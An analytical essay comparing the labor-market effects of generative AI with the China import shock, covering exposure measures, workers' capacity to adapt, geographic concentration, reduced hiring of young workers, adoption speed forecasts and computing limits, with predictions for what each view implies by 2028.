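Economists studying the China shock used China's exports to other rich countries as an instrument, but they have no accepted equivalent for AI. ChatGPT became available in most countries at about the same time, and a company's finances, staff and plans affect both its use of AI and its hiring.

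Data from other countries wouldn't solve the problem in the same way. Danish and American employers both use AI for programming and bookkeeping, but both countries also had a pandemic, a rise in interest rates and a shift to remote work, all of which affected office jobs differently from manual ones. An instrument would need to make some employers adopt AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to how many people they wanted to hire. An ideal one would be an accident that delayed access for a large group of companies by several years.

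The ADP study couldn't compare companies that use AI with those that don't, because its records don't identify the companies, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, and fell least in the states with the least use. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states with many Claude users may also have more of the technology companies and consultancies that were cutting back anyway.

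Exposure to AI is also harder to separate from other changes than exposure to Chinese imports was. Furniture towns, which competed with Chinese imports, had similar kinds of workers to meatpacking towns, which mostly did not. The places that competed with China were also mostly different from those with many routine jobs. Exposure to AI, however, largely overlaps with education and with work that people can do from home. The research on robots had a similar weakness because it depended heavily on the car industry.

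The ADP data also end only three years and seven months after ChatGPT's release. American factories lost 3 million jobs in the same length of time after July 2000, yet in early 2004 economists could not say how many of those jobs had been lost because of China. "The China Syndrome" appeared nine years later, and the study of who took the new jobs in the exposed towns came out only in 2025.

Economists can now see payroll data within weeks or months instead of years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their main results every month, so it should soon be clear whether the gap for young workers is still growing. But economists won't be able to tell what caused the gap unless they can separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in office work since 2020.

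## How generative AI compares with the import surge

Office workers exposed to generative AI are mostly better educated and better paid than the factory workers who competed with Chinese imports, and they are less concentrated in particular towns. If AI eliminated the same number of jobs, it would therefore probably do less lasting harm. But AI could affect many more workers, including those in the occupations that educated people usually turn to when they lose a job. Much of the disagreement about the comparison is about how large the AI shock will be and how fast it will arrive.

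### Education, pay and the number of workers

In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock*, published in June 2026, Adam Ozimek and two colleagues argue that an AI shock would probably be milder than the China shock. (Ozimek is the economist who tested Blinder's offshoring scores.)

Workers are counted here as highly exposed to Chinese imports if those imports grew by at least 15 percent of their industry's output between 1991 and 2007. The increase was 54 percent of output in computers and 77 percent in footwear. About 5 percent of American workers, or 6 million people, were highly exposed. Another 14 percent worked in industries with a smaller increase, and the rest in industries with none.

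For AI, they used Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, in which a task is "exposed" if a language model could do it in half the time. Nobody knows how many of a job's tasks AI has to take over before the job disappears, so they tried several cutoffs. Under 1 percent of workers are in occupations where at least 90 percent of the tasks are exposed, and 27 percent are in occupations where at least half are.

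| | Highly exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| High school education or less | about 60% | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | about a third | 43% |

At the 90 percent cutoff, nearly two-thirds of workers exposed to AI are in the top third of earners. Workers exposed to AI are also better educated than those exposed to Chinese imports were, and the rise in Americans' education since the 1990s explains only part of that difference. Workers exposed to imports were 10 percentage points more likely than other workers of their time to have no education beyond high school, while the groups exposed to AI are 14 to 24 points less likely.

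Pay matters here because low earners lost the most to Chinese imports, while high earners eventually made up nearly all of their losses.

The 5 percent figure leaves out some people the imports harmed, such as miners and truckers who lost business when factories closed. An AI shock would have similar indirect effects, which the AI count also leaves out.

### Savings and the ability to change jobs

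Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated how well the people in each occupation could cope with losing their jobs. Their index gives equal weight to four things:

- how much workers typically have in savings and other liquid assets, after subtracting unsecured debts
- how similar their skills are to those that other occupations require
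- how densely packed jobs are in the areas where they work
- how many of them are 55 or older, which lowers the score

They then ranked 356 occupations that cover about 96 percent of the workforce. A score of 75 means the average worker in an occupation has more capacity to adapt than 75 percent of US workers.

The quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI contains 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for that capacity, and 4.5 million are in between. All the occupations below are in the most exposed quarter.

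| Occupation | AI exposure score | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68 | 100 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53 | 24 | 469,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |

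The clerks and the two groups of secretaries account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million people with low capacity. Women make up 86 percent of the 6.1 million, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

This group is about as large as the 6 million workers who were highly exposed to Chinese imports. Most workers exposed to AI may well be able to adapt, but AI could still harm as many vulnerable people as the import surge did.

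The index also describes whole occupations, but workers within an occupation differ a lot in their savings and prospects. A 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco has more options than a 56-year-old network architect who has spent a whole career at one small company.

The evidence on education is less reassuring than the evidence on savings. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees lost 20 percent of their pay, compared with 3 percent for high school dropouts. One reason is that experienced professionals are often paid more for knowing their employer's business, and that knowledge is worth less elsewhere. Another study they cite found smaller losses among educated workers.

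### Where the exposed workers live

The China shock did much of its damage because job losses were concentrated in a limited number of places. US employers eliminate roughly 30 million jobs in a normal year, and most areas can absorb their share. A town that loses a tenth of its jobs to plant closures cannot easily absorb the loss, especially once local shops start losing customers.

The Economic Innovation Group found that the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next 40 had 3.2 times. For AI, the ten most exposed zones have only 1.2 times the average. Exposure to AI is more even because accountants, programmers and clerks work almost everywhere, whereas toy and furniture factories were concentrated in certain areas.

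An even spread is less reassuring if exposure is high everywhere. Suppose these ratios apply to the share of workers who are highly exposed, and use 5 percent as the average for Chinese imports and 27 percent for AI:

Chinese imports: 5% × 5.8 = 29% of workers in the top ten zones

AI: 27% × 1.2 = 32% of workers in the top ten zones

By this rough calculation, the zones most exposed to AI have about as many highly exposed workers as the zones that competed most with China, and the average zone has nearly as many. At the narrowest cutoff, the figure for AI would be only about 1 percent. Geography is therefore a good reason to expect less harm from a small or medium shock, but not from a very large one.

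Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, expects the damage to be more concentrated. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), a report from his research center, Digital Planet, estimates that AI puts 9.3 million US jobs at risk over the next two to five years, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million. San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco and Seattle are among the cities that could lose the largest shares of their jobs. Many smaller university towns, including Boulder and Ann Arbor, also rank high.

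Chakravorti says in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) that 14 knowledge-based metropolitan areas face 3.6 times the job loss of more traditional manufacturing areas. His estimated losses are still spread more evenly across places than exposure to Chinese imports was. The District of Columbia has the highest risk among the states and territories he studied, at 11.3 percent of jobs, a little under twice the national figure of about 6 percent.

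Manning and Aguirre get a very different map because they count exposed workers who would struggle to find new jobs. These workers make up 2.9 percent of employment in San Jose, below the average of 3.9 percent. The share is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. The range across 927 areas is narrow, from 2.4 to 6.9 percent.

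The two approaches differ widely on web designers. In Chakravorti's model, the occupation loses 55 percent of its jobs, while Manning and Aguirre give it the highest possible score for capacity to adapt. Both could be right if most web designers lose their jobs and then find good ones elsewhere, but whether they can find them depends on what else AI can do by then.

### How the 9.3 million estimate works

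Chakravorti's team started with records of how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* explains that they assumed AI had already automated 25 percent of the most vulnerable tasks, then scaled the other tasks to match. To project future automation, they moved every task along the same S-shaped curve:

ln(a₁ ÷ (1 − a₁)) = ln(a₀ ÷ (1 − a₀)) + 5

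Here a₀ is the share of a task that AI does now and a₁ is the share it will do later. A task that is 1 percent automated today becomes 60 percent automated, and one that is 10 percent automated rises to 94 percent. The team then used a statistical relationship from recent decades to convert lost tasks into lost jobs, with smaller losses for physical work.

The "5" is an assumption, and the method has no fixed way to convert it into years. The estimate also leaves out any jobs that AI creates. The 9.3 million is therefore best read as what could happen if AI takes over most of the tasks people now give it, rather than as a forecast with a reliable date. The ranking of cities is probably more useful than the total, because a change in the speed of automation would affect every city.

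(Angelo's article pairs the 9.3 million jobs with $200 billion in lost income. That is the figure for the slowest scenario, and the one that matches 9.3 million jobs is $757 billion a year.)

### Who gains

American furniture makers lost sales when cheaper Chinese furniture arrived. An accounting firm that starts using AI has lower costs than its competitors, at least until they start using it too. In a podcast that Rogelberg quotes, David Autor calls the China shock "a pure negative competitive shock" for US firms and says many of them will experience AI as higher productivity. He still expects AI to displace workers.

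This difference should help some employees. A furniture plant that closed laid off everyone, but an accounting firm that cuts its junior staff can stay open and keep its partners and managers.

The interests of employers and workers can diverge more with generative AI than they did in the China shock, when a furniture company and its workers both wanted protection from imports. Shares in the financial technology company Block rose by about 20 percent when it announced that it would lay off about 40 percent of its workers in a restructuring around AI, according to Digital Planet.

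AI also competes directly with some companies. After Anthropic released tools that could automate office software tasks, investors reduced the market value of software companies by about $285 billion. AI threatens a firm that sells such software, or a translation agency whose clients switch to a chatbot, much as Chinese competitors threatened US manufacturers.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the two shocks are alike and finds this encouraging. In Rogelberg's article, he argues that cheap Chinese parts helped American businesses grow and that AI will do the same. He points to a 50 percent rise in manufacturing output, measured by real value added, between 2001 and 2024. This evidence is weak because much of the measured growth came from counting faster computers as more output.

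Customers are likely to gain again, this time mainly through cheaper services such as tax advice, though the savings won't make up for a laid-off clerk's lost pay.

Autor has also suggested that AI could help workers in the middle. Gardels, in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, describes Autor's argument that nurses, for example, could use AI to do work that once required a doctor's knowledge, and so earn more. More recently, Autor has warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence," according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. A new analyst who can produce a good report with AI may not know enough to notice when it is wrong.

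### Layoffs and reduced hiring

Factory jobs disappeared mostly through plant closures, while the payroll data on AI so far mainly show reduced hiring of young people. Employers attributed about 49,000 layoffs to AI in the first months of 2026, according to a count that Angelo cites, compared with about 55,000 in all of 2025. Some companies may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and even if AI caused all of these layoffs, the total would be tiny compared with the 30 million jobs lost each year.

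*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) links the fall in hiring to AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps. The study measures a public company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moves with weekly use of them. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1 percent lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2 percent lower over nine months. The decline was mostly in non-senior jobs. Exposure to general AI use had no significant relationship with postings after accounting for agents.

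Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure. Investors might lose confidence in software companies for some other reason just as those companies stop hiring. But if the result holds up, studies that cover only the first two years of chatbots, like the Danish one, may be of little use for predicting the effects of agents.

Reduced hiring is easier on current workers, who keep their jobs and pay. It shifts the harm to people who have never had an office job and so have no severance pay or unemployment benefits. Chinese imports eventually had a similar effect on people who were still children in 2000.

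This weakens the reassuring studies in one respect. Experienced analysts' savings and skills can help them after a layoff, but don't help a graduate whom no one hires. Manning and Aguirre cite research showing that people who graduate in a recession can earn less for years, but their main index makes no allowance for the problems of people under 25. It does lower an occupation's score if many of its workers are over 55.

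The young people affected may not all be graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that the decline was greatest among young workers without a college degree and that unemployment did not rise with it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly threatens people who are well equipped to cope.

### How fast AI could arrive

China's share of the manufactured goods Americans bought grew for 16 years before leveling off. Workers are adopting AI faster. One survey that Manning and Aguirre cite found that the share of US workers using language models rose from 30 percent in December 2024 to 38 percent a year later. But using AI for part of a job is a much smaller change than losing the job.

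The most alarming forecasts come from people who expect AI to improve very quickly. The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed, and unemployment was 4.3 percent in the spring of 2026.

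The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the clearest dates. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

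Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement can help bring about the next one. The China shock had no close equivalent, because selling more goods did not make Chinese factories much better at designing new factories.

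METR's estimate has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The forecasters' dates have also moved a lot. As recently as August, even the one who expected the fastest progress gave only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that AI progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as their best-known scenario predicted, and later data raised this to about 75 percent. Their record suggests their predictions were too early but not wildly wrong, and their forecasts moved toward earlier dates throughout 2026.

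Even if the forecast is right about what AI will be able to do, employers may not use it for all of that work. Most of the work that Blinder scored as possible to offshore stayed in the US. Employers would still have to trust the AI systems, reorganize around them and find enough computing capacity. But AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything could help with much of that too, so adoption might take less time than it did for earlier technologies.

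### The two shocks side by side

| | Chinese imports | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Education of exposed workers | About 60% had a high school education or less | Most have a college degree |
| Pay and savings | Similar numbers of low, middle and high earners | Mostly higher pay and savings, but 6.1 million workers have little capacity to adapt |
| Geography | Top ten zones had 5.8 times average exposure | Top ten zones have 1.2 times average exposure |
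| Size | 5% of workers highly exposed | Under 1% to 27%, depending on the cutoff |
| Speed | Grew over 16 years, then leveled off | Still improving, with forecasts that differ by many years |
| Escape routes | Most other industries were unaffected | Similar jobs in other industries are also exposed |
| Who gains | Consumers, and firms that buy cheaper parts | Customers, and many of the employers that reduce staff |
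| How jobs disappear | Mostly through plant closures | So far, mostly through reduced hiring |

### Whether educated workers could escape again

High earners recovered from the China shock mostly by leaving manufacturing. An accountant at a furniture company could do much the same work at a hospital or a bank, neither of which competed with China. If AI can do the furniture company's accounts, it can probably do the hospital's and the bank's too. The main weakness in the case for a milder shock from AI is that its evidence comes from workers who could move to industries that didn't compete with China.

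If AI affects many jobs, displaced workers would have far fewer other jobs to move to than workers displaced by imports had. For every worker highly exposed to Chinese imports, there were 19 who were not. At the broadest cutoff for AI exposure, there are fewer than three unexposed workers for every exposed one. The jobs that AI is least able to do also tend to pay badly. Digital Planet classifies 38 percent of American workers as safe from AI, mostly in the lowest-paid jobs.

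Manning and Aguirre's measure of skills shows the problem. They score an occupation by how similar it is to every other occupation, giving more weight to large and growing ones:

score = Σ (jobs × similarity × growth) ÷ Σ (jobs × growth)

Growth is 1 for an occupation that stays the same size and 0.5 for one that shrinks by half. Suppose the economy has 100 office jobs, with a similarity of 0.9 to an analyst's job, and 100 manual jobs, with a similarity of 0.3. If neither group grows or shrinks, the analyst's score is:

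(100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.3) ÷ 200 = 0.60

Now suppose AI eliminates half of the office jobs:

(50 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.3) ÷ 150 = 0.50

The score falls by only a sixth, although half of the jobs that suit the analyst have disappeared and 50 other office workers are looking for the same kind of work. The published index also uses government growth projections, which do not assume a collapse in office work. Because the index ranks occupations against one another, it can't show a decline in everyone's prospects.

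Manning and colleagues acknowledge in their Brookings article that the index is most useful when displacement is isolated. They also acknowledge that if AI displaces workers in related occupations at the same time, the number of available jobs may matter more than the workers' characteristics.

Ozimek answers this objection in *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an interview on the podcast The New Bazaar. He points out that educated workers have done better than less educated workers in very different kinds of shock. During the Great Recession, which hit most of the economy, they were less likely to lose their jobs and more likely to be working years later. The most educated third of workers have had lower unemployment than the least educated third since at least 1940. He argues that educated workers can always take a somewhat worse job, while people at the bottom have no worse job to take.

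The Great Recession is the best evidence for his side, because workers couldn't escape it by changing industry. But it reduced spending without making accounting or programming skills obsolete, so employers wanted those skills again when the economy recovered. An AI shock could reduce the value of the skills themselves.

His argument about worse jobs also implies that less educated workers may be the ones who end up unemployed. If a displaced analyst takes a bookkeeper's job, and that bookkeeper takes a receptionist's job, the person left without work may be a receptionist who never went to college. Educated workers would keep their low unemployment rate but earn less. Such displacement could partly explain why young people without degrees seem to be doing badly, though nobody has shown that it does.

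Ozimek notes that San Jose and Raleigh were among the areas most exposed to Chinese imports and did well afterward, because they had many educated people who could start or join other businesses. Both areas now have many software developers and analysts and rank high on Chakravorti's list of places at risk from AI. They may find new industries again, but their success after the China shock depended partly on industries that AI could now disrupt.

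Young people can choose a different career from the start, an option that experienced workers mostly lack. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models these choices using data from LinkedIn profiles. In the model, when automation makes an occupation less attractive, fewer young people enter it, which limits the fall in its relative pay. The model also implies that automating one job can lead to more automation further up the career ladder. For example, a bank that stops hiring junior analysts may later have too few people who know enough to become managers, which gives it a reason to automate management as well.

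### Limits on computing capacity

Ozimek and his colleagues consider a sudden, very large shock unlikely, partly because AI needs data centers that take time to build. Prices of information processing equipment have been rising at the fastest pace since 1959. Political opposition could slow construction further. In the November 2026 elections, people in ten states voted on 40 local measures to restrict data centers, and in 30 of them more than 70 percent voted for the limits, according to Huang (2026), in *The China Shock in the AI Era*.

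How much this protects workers depends on the cost of the computing that would replace them. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $60,000 a year and AI could do the same work with $6,000 of computing. The price of computing could rise to nine times its current level and AI would still be cheaper. If the computing cost $40,000 instead, a 50 percent rise would be enough to save the clerk's job.

Scarce computing capacity will also tend to go where it saves the most money. If the same amount of computing can automate the work of either a programmer who costs $150,000 or a clerk who costs $60,000, a company will start with the programmer. Shortages might therefore give more protection to clerks, who are less able to adapt, than to professionals.

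Local restrictions are a weaker limit than they seem, because an office in Boston can use a data center in another state or country. Ozimek doubts that companies could quickly obtain enough computing to replace 5, 10 or 15 million workers, but a smaller loss could still be serious. The largest of the main estimates of US jobs lost to Chinese imports is 2.4 million, so AI could match the China shock with about half the computing needed to replace 5 million workers.

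### Interest rates, growth and demand

The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it could do little for a furniture-making town while the rest of the economy was healthy. If AI raised unemployment everywhere, the Fed could cut rates, and Congress could cut taxes or spend more. The Economic Innovation Group considers this an important advantage of a widespread shock.

This reply is right about total spending. If laid-off office workers stop buying furniture, lower interest rates can help replace the lost sales. But lower rates can't make an employer choose a person over cheaper software. Extra spending on new houses would create jobs for builders, but AI might handle the additional mortgage applications. Total employment could recover even if many office jobs did not, much as furniture towns regained jobs that went to people other than the former furniture workers.

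This kind of help does not always work quickly either. The Fed cut its main rate almost to zero in December 2008, and unemployment was still above 8 percent three years later.

Ozimek also argues that AI could replace millions of workers only if it made the economy far more productive. Governments would then have more money to help people, and growing businesses would have more reason to hire, whereas furniture towns had no such boom when their plants closed.

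That is probably true of the country's total income, but displaced workers would share in it only if they found new work or received help. If an insurance company replaces $1 million of clerks' wages with AI, the savings go first to its shareholders, its customers and its AI supplier. Some of that money will pay for other people's work, but perhaps not soon. Quartz reports one view that companies are already using AI to cut costs, but that the new products and jobs it makes possible could be years away. Chakravorti expects displaced knowledge workers to lobby effectively, so government help might come faster than it did for factory workers.

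Demand for office work could also rise as it becomes cheaper. Slok gives the example of radiologists, whose numbers have grown by about 10 percent over the past decade even though AI can do part of the work of reading scans. *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It* (Pethokoukis, 2025) gives the example of Walmart, whose executives expect total staff to stay roughly constant as machines take over some tasks and the business grows.

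Examples like these show that automation doesn't have to reduce employment, but they come from jobs in which people still do much of the work. If AI lets accountants do twice as much, accounting firms have to sell twice as much to keep everyone employed. If AI doubles their output again two years later, sales have to reach four times the original level. People and companies may want more accounting than they buy now, but probably not without limit. And if AI eventually does the whole job, firms can meet extra demand by adding computers, without hiring accountants.

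The replies are therefore more convincing for a moderate shock than for the one the AI Futures Project expects. Ozimek and his colleagues largely accept this, writing that comparisons with the China shock would be "pointless" if AI transformed the labor market almost overnight.

### What each side would expect by 2028

Few of the forecasts come with dates, but the arguments behind them imply different results by the end of 2028.

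| | If the AI shock is milder than the China shock | If it is larger and faster |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced office workers | Employment in exposed occupations stays steady or grows | Employment falls, including among people over 35 |
| People who lose office jobs | Most soon find work at similar pay | Searches are long, and even high earners take large pay cuts |
| Young workers | The gap between more and less exposed occupations stops growing as people choose other careers | The gap keeps growing and reaches people in their thirties |
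| Unemployment | Stays low unless there is an ordinary recession | Rises in most of the country while output keeps growing |
| Cities such as San Jose and Boston | Do about as well as other cities | Fall behind, with job losses spreading to local shops and restaurants |

The first two rows are the most informative. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in exposed occupations was still growing in mid-2026, so a clear fall would be a reversal. The pay of displaced professionals would test whether they can still escape the damage, as they did in the China shock. A continued fall in entry-level hiring would be less informative, because both sides can explain it.

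Some of the alarming forecasts can be tested sooner than others. The AI Futures Project considered it likely that a superhuman AI researcher would exist by January 2028 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If there is no such researcher by then and no slowdown, the project will have been wrong. It gave AI that can automate all white-collar work only a 35 to 65 percent chance of existing by then, so the absence of that AI would be much weaker evidence against its forecasts. Chakravorti's range of two to five years runs from March 2028 to March 2031, so small losses in 2028 would cast doubt only on the faster end of it.
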